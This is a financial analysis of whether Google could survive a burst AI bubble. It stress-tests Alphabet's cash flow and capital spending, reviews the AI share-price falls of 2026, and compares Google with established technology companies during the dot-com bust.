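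In the severe case, advertising revenue falls by 20%, more than twice the drop in the worst quarter of the pandemic, and stays there for a year. Google Cloud also loses a third of its revenue, or $40.9 billion. These two losses come to $77.6 billion after traffic payments and tax. Every tenant whose rent Google has guaranteed also defaults, which adds $4 billion a year, and all $22.8 billion of guarantees on power equipment falls due within 12 months. The calculation excludes the value of the buildings and equipment Google would receive in return.

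| $ billion a year | No bust | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow at the Q3 2026 rate | 169.2 | 169.2 | 169.2 |
| Lost advertising and Cloud income, after traffic payments and tax | 0 | −21.8 | −77.6 |
| Backstops and guarantees | 0 | 0 | −26.8 |
| **Cash available for capital expenditure** | **169.2** | **147.4** | **64.8** |
| Free cash flow if capital expenditure stays at $205.4 billion | −36.2 | −58.0 | −140.6 |
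| Free cash flow if Google halves it to $102.7 billion | 66.5 | 44.7 | −37.9 |

Free cash flow would be zero if capital expenditure equaled the figure in the bold row. To reach that level, Google would have to cut its capital expenditure by 18% without any bust, by 28% in the mild case, and by 68% in the severe case.

Google can stay solvent through a shortfall as long as it has cash to cover it. At full spending, the $162.5 billion it held in reserve in June would cover the shortfall for nearly three years in the mild case and about 14 months in the severe case. If Google halved its capital expenditure, the reserve would last more than nine years even in the severe case, because the yearly shortfall would drop to about $15 billion after Google paid the power guarantees, which fall due only once.

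These periods are somewhat too long because free cash flow leaves out some regular payments. Google pays about $12 billion a year in dividends. It also spends roughly $24 billion a year covering employees' taxes on the shares they receive as pay, and keeps back some of those shares in exchange. With both payments included, the reserve would last about 11 months in the severe case at full spending. Google could suspend the dividend, though, and the tax bill would shrink if its share price fell.

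Other simplifications make the test too harsh. It assumes that Google cuts no jobs, saves no electricity and raises no new money for a year. It also assumes that customers' unpaid bills, inventory and similar items keep absorbing cash at the third-quarter rate, but a company with shrinking sales normally stops building up inventory. That alone would save Google about $13 billion a year.

Alphabet could probably still raise new money, but at a worse price. If its shares fell to half of what investors paid in June, it would have to issue about 800 million more, or 6.5% of the total, to cover the whole severe-case shortfall of $140.6 billion. That would be painful for shareholders but not ruinous. Finding buyers would be harder, since the sale would be much larger than Anthropic's record offering and would take place during a crash.

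The planned increase in spending could change these results more than any of the simplifications. If Google spent $300 billion a year, the severe case would leave it $235 billion short, and even without a bust, today's operating cash flow would fall $131 billion short. Google expects revenue from the new data centres to cover the gap, but in a bust that revenue might not come, and Google would already have paid for the data centres.

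### Could Google really halve its spending?

In a severe bust, Google's position would depend mostly on how fast it could cut spending, and the first year would probably be difficult because of its existing contracts. In June it had $200.7 billion of short-term commitments, almost as much as a year of capital expenditure at the current rate. Some of that is for electricity, content and parts for TPU systems, but Alphabet doesn't publish how much. If it is a quarter, about $150 billion is for Google's own equipment and buildings. To cut capital expenditure to $103 billion, Google would then have to persuade suppliers to cancel or postpone almost a third of those orders.

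If none of them agreed, Google would spend about $150 billion on capital expenditure in the first year of a severe bust and have a shortfall of about $86 billion. Its reserve would fall from $162.5 billion to about $77 billion, or to about $41 billion if it kept paying dividends and employees' taxes. Google would still be solvent, with little debt due, but it would have used most of its reserve.

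Whether Google could pay in later years would depend on how long the slump lasted. The June commitments beyond the first year came to about $610 billion. If nine tenths of that fell due by the end of 2030, and three quarters was for capital expenditure, Google would owe about $118 billion a year for capital expenditure. In a severe bust, it would have about $88 billion a year to cover this after settling the power guarantees. To make up the remaining $30 billion a year, it would have to borrow, sell shares, cut other costs or get suppliers to wait. The larger commitments Google had made by September would widen that gap.

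A company with Google's profits could borrow $30 billion a year for some time. Google would therefore become insolvent only if advertising revenue stayed down by a fifth for several years, suppliers refused every delay, and lenders turned it away, which is an unlikely combination. Its research budget would be in danger much earlier, because managers would look for savings wherever contracts allowed, and researchers' salaries are easier to cut than guaranteed chip orders.

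In risk factors added in 2026, Alphabet warns investors that if customers or partners fail to meet their obligations, it may "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" and not receive the payments it is owed. It also added a warning that trouble raising money could restrict its investment. Companies list many risks that never happen, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Alphabet had much less reason to mention these two when it was paying for everything out of its own earnings.

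### Profit after the building stops

Even if Google stopped building, depreciation on what it had already bought would keep reducing its profit. So far Google has deducted very little of the new spending from its profit. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion in depreciation.

Part of the delay comes from construction. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready to use, and in June Google had $122.8 billion of assets that were not ready, up from $78.6 billion in December. These are mostly unfinished data centres and the equipment for them. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of the cost of the computing infrastructure Google already uses, and land and buildings make up most of the rest. If the unfinished assets have the same mix, and Google depreciates equipment over six years and buildings over 25, they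 will add about $14 billion a year to depreciation, whether or not Google orders more servers.

In the severe case, lost revenue and rent guarantees would reduce Google's operating income from about $162 billion a year to $65 billion. The extra depreciation would reduce it further, to about $51 billion. Google would still be profitable, but with less than a third of its current operating income. If it kept building for another year at the current rate, it would spend the cash first, and then depreciation would rise by a further $24 billion, reducing operating income to about $27 billion.

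Google calculates depreciation on the assumption that its servers will be useful for six years. If it cut that to four, the yearly charge on them would rise by half. If a group of data centres could no longer earn back its recorded cost, Google would have to write down its value immediately. Google's property and equipment stood at $321.2 billion in June. Writing off a fifth of that would cost $64 billion, enough to turn the $51 billion profit into a loss.

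A write-down uses no cash, because Google would have spent the money years earlier, and it reduces later depreciation. A single loss caused by a write-down would therefore be weak evidence about whether Google could pay its bills or its researchers. But Google would not have stayed profitable that year, even though its search business was still making money.

### Strong demand or a lost cushion?

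The optimistic reading is that Google has chosen a different way to pay for its growth. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, a research note for S&P Global, described surging demand for Cloud in the quarter when free cash flow turned negative. By the third quarter, Cloud revenue had doubled in a year and its profit margin had widened. The analyst Dan Ives called the results "the Cloud print we have been waiting for". Luke Lango, another analyst, told clients that Google had a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of customers. Gerut quoted both on the day of the results.

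There is a good case for this view. If a company can earn high returns on new data centres and raise money cheaply, it should build them sooner than its own cash flow allows. Google raised its money while its shares were expensive and lenders were willing, and it still has much of it. Many firms that ran into trouble in past busts had waited to raise money until they were desperate for it. Google could also return to positive free cash flow by cutting its spending by less than a fifth, if its contracts allowed.

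The other reading is that Google has spent the cushion Hassabis was relying on. Lango's note also supports this reading, since he wrote that Alphabet was now paying for the build-out "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Cash from Google's operations covered about 96% of its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, so his description is too simple for the year as a whole, but it is a fair account of where things are heading. Rijo reports that free cash flow over the past 12 months was $19.7 billion, 73% less than a year earlier. It will shrink again if Google meets its fourth-quarter forecast.

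Strong demand explains why Google is spending so much, but it doesn't show whether Google would be fine in a burst, when demand and funding disappear. Applying the severe case to Google's 2025 figures is a more useful test of Hassabis's claim. Google's operations brought in about $165 billion that year. The same percentage losses in advertising and Cloud would have cost it $55 billion, and the smaller guarantees it had then would have cost $7 billion. It would have had $102 billion available for capital expenditure of $91 billion.

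Based on its accounts at the time of Hassabis's interview, Google could have gone through a severe bust without cutting construction and still had $11 billion of free cash flow. On the figures for the third quarter of 2026, the same bust would leave it $141 billion short. Higher capital expenditure accounts for about three quarters of that change. It is also the part Google could do most to reverse, though its suppliers would limit how quickly.

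## How did Google fare when AI shares fell in 2026?

Alphabet's Class A shares fell from a high of $408.61 in May 2026 to $265.29 on 20 November, a loss of about 35%. Other AI shares also dropped sharply in the second half of the year. These falls only partly test Hassabis's claim, because they show how badly investors thought an AI slump would hurt Google but not whether the investors were right.

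### From July to early December

The first sharp fall came on 23 July, when Alphabet's shares lost more than 7% after its second-quarter results. Cloud revenue had grown 82%, well above forecasts, but the company had raised its spending plans and reported negative free cash flow. The fund manager Jason Lemire said investors used to welcome higher capital expenditure, but "now it is the less the better" (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). An index of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) fell 4.8% that day. At around $320, Alphabet's shares were already in a bear market, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 8.3% for the year.

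On 29 October, the day after its third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, their largest one-day percentage fall since the company listed in 2004. At times that day, its market value was down by around half a trillion dollars. Other technology shares fell too, according to Bloomberg's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet's record plunge revives AI fears* (2026).

A week later, on 5 November, investors sold shares in almost every company connected with AI data centres. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 4.4%, according to the German article *Nach Nasdaq-Beben* (2026). Microsoft had closed at a record high the day before.

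The worst week ended on Friday 20 November. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, lost 10.4% that week, and chip shares had their worst week since 2001. On the Friday, Nvidia fell 14% and the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its October record, according to AsiaOne's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026).

Shares then recovered quickly. The S&P 500 rose 5.6% in the following week, its best since April 2025 (KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026)). Alphabet's largest gain came on 30 November, when it rose 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Google's Gemini Neon model among the best available, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). That took the shares to about $295, almost exactly their price before the week ending 20 November. Anthropic's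 shares rose 15.86% that day. If Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, as International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy Alphabet Stock?* (2026) reports, the stake could explain about a seventh of Alphabet's gain.

AI shares fell again on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Nvidia lost 7.81% and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Even so, the S&P 500 closed 5.6% above its level on 20 November.

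### Google compared with other AI companies

In a newsletter on 23 November, the economist Dean Baker listed the week's share-price falls for the largest data-centre builders and the year's falls for the companies that had lost most (Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*). The table adds Alphabet's change over the year, calculated from a share price of about $313 at the end of 2025.

| Change in share price, % | Week to 20 November | 2026 to 20 November |
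|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −10.3 | −15 |
| Microsoft | −7.5 | – |
| Amazon | −7.4 | – |
| Meta | −12.6 | – |
| Nvidia | – | −32.7 |
| Oracle | – | −48.1 |
| CoreWeave | – | −44.8 |

In the worst week, Google's established business gave its shareholders no obvious protection. Alphabet fell about as much as the Nasdaq 100 and roughly three percentage points more than Microsoft and Amazon, its main competitors in cloud computing. Cash flow doesn't explain the difference well, because Amazon fell slightly less than Microsoft, the only one of the four big builders that still had positive free cash flow.

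The figures for the year fit Hassabis's argument better. Alphabet's shares fell about a third as much as those of Oracle or CoreWeave, which had both borrowed heavily to build data centres. Baker notes that Oracle, unlike the larger builders, has no other "massively profitable" business to support its construction, and that its bonds now yield as much as junk debt, which means lenders see a serious risk of default. Nvidia's fall shows that large profits aren't enough if they depend on continued AI construction, but most of Google's profits don't depend on it.

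Ehsan (2026) reports in *Amazon Won November Among the Magnificent 7 Stocks. Nvidia Lost 25%* that by the end of November, Alphabet was down only 5.7% for the year, while Amazon was up 12.1%. Measured from their highs, Amazon was down 9%, Microsoft 12%, Alphabet 28% and Nvidia 36%. Alphabet's decline was thus closer to Nvidia's than to those of the other two cloud companies. One reason is that Alphabet's price had doubled in seven months of 2025, so it had further to fall.

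### What caused the falls?

The July and October falls began with Google's own results. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reported that investors in October were weighing spending that exceeded cash flow, weak earnings from AI Mode and a warning that capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell 18.67% over the month, compared with 15.19% for Meta, 10.39% for Nvidia and 3.53% for Amazon. Investors were worried about what Google owed and planned to spend, neither of which Hassabis had included in his argument.

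Most causes of the November fall were common to AI companies. The main one was doubt that AI would earn enough to pay for the chips and data centres. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to raise interest rates in December, which would make borrowing more expensive and future profits worth less today. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) also cites fears of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November.

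The elections may have been less of a threat to Google than to its suppliers. Some of the winning candidates wanted to slow data-centre construction, which would reduce chip makers' sales but could give Google and its rivals a reason to spend less. The first market reaction fits this, as all of the Magnificent Seven except Nvidia and Tesla rose on 4 November (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Nvidia And Tesla Left Behind, As Rest Of Mag7 Rally*). One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and the sell-off on 5 November hit the whole sector.

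Huang suddenly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and then unexpectedly returned. Lawmakers questioned him about advanced Nvidia chips that had ended up in China, and regulators were examining the company's accounting. Nvidia lost 25.45% in November while Alphabet gained 5.47%, so investors clearly didn't think most of these problems applied to Google. Nvidia's problems could still spread, however. Baker suspects that financing deals Huang arranged had been supporting the wider AI economy, and if Nvidia ended them, some of its customers might struggle to pay for computing power.

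Google also had some problems in November. *Alphabet Is Most Beat Down AI Company* (McIntyre, 2026) lists a shaky deal with Apple, a rival chatbot that was gaining ground and the cost of Google's data centres. International Business Times reported that shares in Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, fell more than 12% on 20 November after unconfirmed reports that Google planned to ship fewer chips in 2027. If the reports are right, Google might need fewer chips itself, which would save cash and make a bust easier to survive, or it might have found fewer outside buyers than it hoped, which would be an early sign of a bust.

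### Has the bubble burst?

A burst, as defined at the start, requires a large and lasting fall in prices and a sharp drop in new funding. The falls were large. Chip shares fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). But they had doubled in the first half of the year, so part of the fall only reversed that rise.

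It is too early to say whether the falls will last. Most of the decline came in about six weeks, and Alphabet regained its loss from the worst week within six trading days. The chip index rose back above 10,000 on 3 December, then fell 6.4% the next day (Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

New funding had not dropped sharply. Anthropic completed its record share offering in the middle of the worst week. Its shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price in the following days, but by 30 November they were at about $106. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The yields on Oracle's bonds show that lenders had become choosier, which often happens before funding dries up more generally, but it had not done so by early December.

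Earnings had mostly held up as well. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter and Amazon's grew 39%. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) reports that analysts blamed the November fall on a reassessment of risk, not on collapsing earnings.

OpenAI is the most worrying exception. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Two months without growth is serious for a company that has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. But Xinhua mentions a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, and some customers may have gone to competitors, including Google, so slow growth at this one laboratory doesn't yet show that demand for AI as a whole has stalled.

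So the bubble, if there is one, had not burst by 4 December. Shares in some AI companies were in deep bear markets, but other AI companies could still raise money. The fall could still be the start of a burst. In September, John Higgins of Capital Economics said there were "plenty of signs" of a late-stage bubble, and his firm's best guess was that it would start to burst in 2027 (CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*).

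### Baker's doubts and the case for buying

Baker had thought that the largest data-centre builders could avoid serious harm if the bubble burst, because cancelling their construction plans would save them money on projects unlikely to pay off. He wrote that Google's 10.3% loss was "undermining my story".

He may have conceded too much. Google was still expanding its spending plans when its shares fell, and investors had sold its shares in July and October partly for that reason. If they dislike the spending, announcing a cut might raise the share price, as Baker's original view implies. The quick recovery also suggests that one week's loss is weak evidence.

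A better reason to doubt Baker's original view is that Google has already signed contracts for much of the construction. If the bubble burst, Google would also lose Cloud customers, and its stakes in AI companies would fall in value. Investors may have sold because they expected those losses, but a share price reflects all their expectations together, so it can't show which ones drove the selling.

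Many analysts thought the selling had gone too far. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank called the market "very oversold" just before the rebound. *Nach Nasdaq-Beben* had already described Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia as bargains after the fall on 5 November. By the start of December, Morgan Stanley expected Alphabet's decline since the summer to end (IT-Times' *Alphabet-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026)).

Anyone who followed Chadha's advice and bought Alphabet at the close on 20 November had gained about 11% by the end of the month. But "oversold" means a price has fallen unusually fast, and a rebound doesn't prove the lower price was wrong. Analysts' average target for Alphabet was about $396, roughly 50% above its price on 20 November. That gap offers limited reassurance, because analysts often lower their targets only after a share has fallen, and $396 is close to the May high.

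Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that investors were giving up the idea that unlimited AI spending could support the stock market, but he didn't think the broader rise in shares since 2022 was over. If he is right, Google's shares could stay well below their peak even if the AI bubble doesn't burst.

### Which senses of "fine" did the falls test?

Only the effect on shareholders has been tested directly, and their losses depend on when they bought. Investors who bought new shares from Alphabet in June paid about $350 each. They were down by about a quarter on 20 November and still down about 16% at the end of the month. Someone who bought at the $4 trillion valuation of Davos week had lost roughly a tenth by then. The shares would have to rise 38% from $295 to return to their May high. Half a year is too short to judge whether shareholders will recover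 their losses, but Hassabis's assurance that "we will be fine" did not protect them from losing money in that time.

The falls hardly tested Google's solvency. A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, but it does mean the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount. To match the proceeds of its June sale of 86 million ordinary shares, Google would have needed to sell about 115 million at the November low, still less than 1% of its total shares. The test would be more serious if investors refused to buy shares at any reasonable price, and Anthropic's record offering that same week suggests that they were far from doing so.

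Any effect on profit will take longer to appear. Alphabet's next results, due on 3 February 2027, will include paper gains or losses based on share prices at the end of December, and will show whether advertisers cut back. Shoppers had not cut back by late November, when online spending on Black Friday rose 11.1% to a record $13.1 billion. The job market looked weaker, as American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. Economists had expected a gain of about 85,000.

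The economy may also depend on AI more than those shopping figures suggest. According to KSL, American growth was coming largely from technology companies' AI construction and from spending by upper-income households, the people most likely to own shares. If construction stopped and share prices stayed low, both sources of growth would weaken together, and advertisers would sell less. By early December, construction had not stopped and share prices had not stayed low, so Google's advertising income had not yet been tested under the conditions in Hassabis's claim.

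Google was still planning to raise its capital expenditure in 2027, and it has not had to choose between funding its research laboratory and its data centres. It might have to if AI funding dried up while its suppliers still expected payment.

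## What happened to established companies in earlier technology busts?

Having an established business did not reliably protect technology companies when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Microsoft stayed profitable throughout, but France Telecom needed a rescue even though its operating income was still rising, and creditors took over the British manufacturer Marconi.

The dot-com bust met both parts of the definition of a burst. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) reports that the Nasdaq fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. New commitments to venture funds for internet companies dropped from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. But 27 internet companies with venture funding still listed their shares in the six months after March 2000, so Anthropic's successful listing in November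 2026 doesn't rule out the early stages of a burst.

The table compares eight companies near the peak and about two years into the bust. All except Amazon entered the boom with an older business to fall back on.

| Company (years compared) | Revenue, billion | Net profit or loss, billion | Debt, billion | Fall in share price | Peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2000, 2002) | $23.0 to $28.4 | $9.4 to $7.8 | None | 65% | 2016 |
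| Cisco (2000, 2002) | $18.9 to $18.9 | $2.7 to $1.9 | None | 89% | 2025 |
| Amazon (2000, 2002) | $2.8 to $3.9 | −$1.4 to −$0.1 | $2.1 to $2.3 | 94% | 2009 |
| BT (2000, 2002) | £16.1 to £18.4 | £2.1 to −£2.9 | £8.7 to £13.7, after £27.9 in 2001 | 80% | Never |
| France Telecom (1999, 2002) | €27.2 to €46.6 | €2.8 to −€20.7 | €14.6 to €68.0 | 97% | Never |
| Marconi (2001, 2003) | £4.9 to £1.9 | £0.2 to −£0.8 | About £4.0 before its creditors took over | Over 99% | Never |
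| Lucent (2000, 2002) | $28.9 to $12.3 | $1.2 to −$11.8 | About $6.5 to $3.4 | 99% | Never |
| Nortel (2000, 2002) | $30.3 to $10.6 | −$3.5 to −$3.6 | About $2 to $4 | 99% | Never |

Most of the figures come from company accounts, and the companies' financial years end in different months. BT's revenue and profit cover only the businesses it kept. Debt for BT and France Telecom is net of cash, and the share-price falls exclude dividends.

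### Microsoft and Cisco

Microsoft's position was the most like Google's of the eight. It dominated its market and was fighting an antitrust case. A judge ordered its break-up in June 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Microsoft's revenue grew every year through the bust. It wrote off about $9 billion on its investments over two years, mostly stakes in cable and telephone companies, and still made a profit. Its spending on research and development rose from $3.8 billion to $4.3 billion.

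Microsoft was therefore fine in the first three senses, but its shares did not pass their December 1999 peak until October 2016, by which time annual profit had more than doubled. Counting dividends, investors who bought at the peak waited about 15 years to get their money back. They had paid too much, at nearly 80 times the company's latest annual profit.

Alphabet's shares have never been that expensive in this boom. When they peaked in May 2026, the company was worth about $5 trillion, or roughly 39 times its operating income after tax for the four quarters to September. By the end of November the multiple was about 28. If Google's profits hold up, its shareholders should recover sooner than Microsoft's did, but rising depreciation puts those profits at considerable risk.

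Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was also profitable and free of debt. But many of its customers were building networks with investors' money, and when that money ran out, Cisco's revenue fell 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion in early 2001. It had ordered parts for sales that never came and took a charge of about $2.2 billion for the excess. Cisco lost money that year but was never close to insolvency, since it had about $20 billion of cash and investments.

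Cisco's market value fell from over $500 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion by October 2002, Fortune (2026) reports. The shares closed at $80.25 in December 2025, just above their record of $80.06 from 27 March 2000 (CNBC, *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak*, 2025). In *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025) credit the recovery to a surge in spending on AI. Someone who had bought at the peak was still behind after inflation, because $80 in 2000 bought about as much as $150 did in 2025.

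Google's advertising business is more like Microsoft's, and its cloud business is more like Cisco's. Cloud brought in about a quarter of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a cloud collapse on Cisco's scale would affect a much smaller part of the company.

### Amazon's well-timed bond sale

Amazon survived the dot-com bust, though by Hassabis's reasoning it should have failed. It was a young retailer that lost $1.4 billion in 2000 and had no older business to cover its losses. But in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, it sold €690 million (about $680 million) of bonds that it did not have to repay for ten years.

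By the middle of 2001, Amazon had just over $600 million in cash and securities, less than the bond sale had raised. Without the bonds, it would probably have needed new money during the bust, when raising it was hard. Amazon cut 1,300 jobs, about 15% of its staff, and made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001.

Amazon's survival shows that long-term funding raised before a crash can substitute for profits, at least for a while. Google similarly sold shares and very long-dated bonds in 2026, while investors were still eager to buy. But unlike Amazon, which used its funding to stay in business, Google has committed to spend far more than it raised.

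### BT and France Telecom: steady income, too much debt

BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, took on heavy debt despite having a large and steady income. Its continuing businesses generated between £5.0 billion and £5.6 billion of operating cash flow in each of the three years to March 2002, according to BT's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2002* (2002). Its net debt more than tripled in a single year, to £27.9 billion, as it bought mobile phone companies and licences for third-generation networks. In early 2001, almost a year after the peak, it was still paying £4.6 billion for the 45% of a German operator that it didn't already own.

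BT's rescue came mostly from its shareholders. In June 2001 it raised £5.9 billion by selling them new shares, the largest such sale in British corporate history at the time. It also sold its directories business and its stakes in Japanese and Spanish operators, spun off its mobile arm and skipped two dividends. Within a year its net debt had halved. Some of the assets sold for good prices, including the Japanese stakes, which brought in more than four times what BT had paid.

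France Telecom is the clearest example of an established company that got into trouble despite a strong old business. Its operating income rose every year from 1999 to 2002, from €4.5 billion to €6.8 billion (France Telecom, 2003). But in 2000 it spent €40.6 billion on acquisitions and other investments, including €21.7 billion in cash for the British mobile company Orange. Its net debt quadrupled that year, to €61.0 billion. Interest used up most of its operating income, and in 2002 it lost €20.7 billion, largely because it had to write down what it had bought.

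The more urgent problem was how soon France Telecom had to repay its debt. It owed €48.9 billion in repayments between 2003 and 2005, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2018/1616* (2018), but its operations brought in only €11.8 billion in 2002. In July 2002, the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut the company's credit rating to one step above junk and said the French government's promise of support was helping to keep it at that level.

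The government, which owned 56% of France Telecom, provided €9 billion of a €15 billion share sale in 2003. RTÉ's *France Telecom €15 billion rescue* reported that the new shares cost €14.50 each. At that price, the company had to issue about a billion of them, nearly doubling the total. The rescue worked, and operating income reached €9.5 billion in 2003, but Google has no government shareholder to provide similar support. An investor who had bought France Telecom shares at €219 in 2000 had still lost more than 90% and now owned a smaller share of the company.

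### How GEC's cash disappeared

At the start of the boom, Marconi was still called the General Electric Company (GEC), a cautious British group whose products ranged from defence electronics to washing machines. Its former head, Arnold Weinstock, was famous for hoarding cash and left his successors large reserves. The Independent's *From blue-chip giant to hi-tech flop* puts them at £2.6 billion, while IMD's *Marconi*, a business-school summary, gives £1 billion for 1996.

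In January 1999 GEC's new managers agreed to sell its defence business to British Aerospace. By June they had spent $6.6 billion on two American telecoms equipment makers, and GEC then renamed itself Marconi. Investors liked the strategy, and the shares peaked at about £12.50 in 2000, valuing the company at £35 billion.

Marconi, which sold equipment to telephone companies, was slow to admit it was in trouble when they stopped buying. It told investors in the spring of 2001 to expect growth, then warned in July that profits would halve, and its shares lost about half their value in a day. Its revenue was £4.9 billion in the year to March 2001 and £1.9 billion two years later, according to Marconi's *Form 20-F* (2003). It owed £2.2 billion to banks and £1.8 billion to bondholders. These creditors took 99.5% of the business in exchange for most of the debt (Lightwave's *Marconi unveils GBP4bn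 debt-for-equity restructuring*), and Marconi called its old shares "effectively worthless".

GEC's shareholders did not lose everything, because the defence sale also gave them 37% of British Aerospace. That sale is the main reason Marconi is only a partial warning for Google, because GEC's managers sold most of its strong established business, whereas Google still owns Search. The two companies are more alike in how quickly their cash positions changed. GEC's reserve would have carried it through a bad slump in 1996, but it was gone by 2001. Google's free cash flow changed nearly as fast in 2026, though Google has spent the money on its own data centres, which it can use or rent out, rather than on buying other companies at peak prices.

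### Lucent, Nortel and the customers who couldn't pay

Lucent, once the equipment arm of the American telephone company AT&T, kept its sales growing by lending customers the money to buy its products. Its sales staff ignored warnings about which customers could repay, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). Lucent gave one customer, the young telephone company Winstar, a credit line of up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million.

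When a customer that borrowed from its supplier fails, the supplier loses future sales as well as the loan. Lucent lost $1.02 billion in the last three months of 2000, compared with a profit of $1.08 billion a year earlier (Knowledge at Wharton). It also used up $2.2 billion of cash in those three months.

Lucent's shrinking market hurt it more than bad loans did. The company set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over its 2001 and 2002 financial years, about an eighth of its $28 billion in net losses. Revenue fell to $12.3 billion in 2002, according to the Associated Press' *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002), less than half its level two years earlier.

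Nortel, Lucent's Canadian competitor, also lent to customers and bought other companies at very high prices, mostly with its own shares. It lost $27.3 billion in 2001. Both companies survived the bust, but Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut its research and development spending from about $3.5 billion in 2001 to $1.5 billion in 2003. Scientists at Bell Labs had invented the transistor, and the lab was at least as celebrated in its day as Google DeepMind is now. BT had a debt crisis in the same years but spent slightly more on research in 2002 than in 2000. One difference is that BT's customers kept paying, and it could raise money from shareholders and by selling assets. Lucent had lost most of its sales, so it had to cut its operating costs.

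### What happened to the start-ups?

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller studied how many internet start-ups survived, starting with 1,142 funding requests that one American venture fund received around the end of the boom. They kept the 788 internet businesses that had launched a product and left usable records, then checked current and archived websites to see which were still operating in 2004. A business counted as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the original service.

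By that measure, 48% survived. Kirsch said in The Bulletin's *Survival lessons from archives of dot-com era* that most people guess about 90% failed. After 1999, an average of 14% of the businesses closed each year, close to the 15% among American car makers in the 1900s. The amount of private investment a business had received had no measurable effect on its chances of survival.

A company's survival did not guarantee that its investors did well. Of the 138 businesses that had raised at least $3 million, half had closed by 2004. Those businesses and 17 others that gave investors a chance to cash out together returned about −44% a year. The remaining 52 were still private, and their value was unknown.

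The study covers only businesses that had applied to the same fund, and Goldfarb and colleagues found signs that the archive contained too many weak ones, which would make survival look rarer than it was. Counting takeovers as survival would make it look more common, though only 57 of the survivors had been bought. Investors also chose which businesses to fund, so the lack of a link between funding and survival doesn't prove that funding was useless.

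The study provides little evidence about how a bust affects an established company. Of the businesses in its sample, 59% reported no outside funding. Many could presumably shrink to a few people and a website, and an owner might keep such a business going for years. Google can't shrink like that, because it has suppliers to pay and data centres to run.

The results are more useful for thinking about Google's customers. Half of today's AI start-ups might survive a burst but buy much less computing power than they do now. The largest AI laboratories would find it harder to survive by shrinking, because their products are so expensive to run.

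### What separated the outcomes

No single factor explains all eight cases. Marconi failed because of its debt, but Amazon survived despite its own, and Nortel had little debt in 2000. The table shows where Google stands on each likely cause.

| Factor | In the 2000–02 bust | Google in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, and when it falls due | Microsoft and Cisco had none. Amazon had years to repay. France Telecom had to repay €48.9 billion in three years. | $98.2 billion of long-term debt in June and more since, but only $2.0 billion of notes due within a year of June |
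| Commitments made near the peak | BT, France Telecom and Marconi bought companies or licences. Cisco ordered too many parts. | $811.0 billion of purchase commitments in June, largely signed in 2026 |
| Lending to customers | Lucent and Nortel lent to young telephone companies that failed. | Mostly shares in customers instead of loans, plus $48.0 billion of data-centre backstops |
| Sales that depended on the boom | Cisco, Lucent, Nortel and Marconi sold to companies that were building networks. | Cloud, about a quarter of revenue, sells partly to AI companies |
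| Displacement of the core product | Windows kept its position. BT's revenue from fixed-line calls fell 11% in two years. | AI answers replace some ordinary searches, but Google supplies many of those answers itself |

Google looks safest when judged by its debt. BT's net debt at its peak was about 11 times the yearly operating profit of the businesses it kept, and France Telecom's was more than 12 times its operating income. Google's long-term debt in June was less than one year's operating income, and the company had more than enough cash and securities to repay it.

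Google looks much less safe if its purchase commitments are treated as debt. In June, those commitments and its borrowing together equaled nearly six years of operating income, about half of BT's ratio. The comparison is too harsh on Google in one way, because it will receive chips, electricity and other goods for its money, while BT had already spent what it owed. But chips ordered during a boom might be worth much less in a bust, as happened with Cisco's parts.

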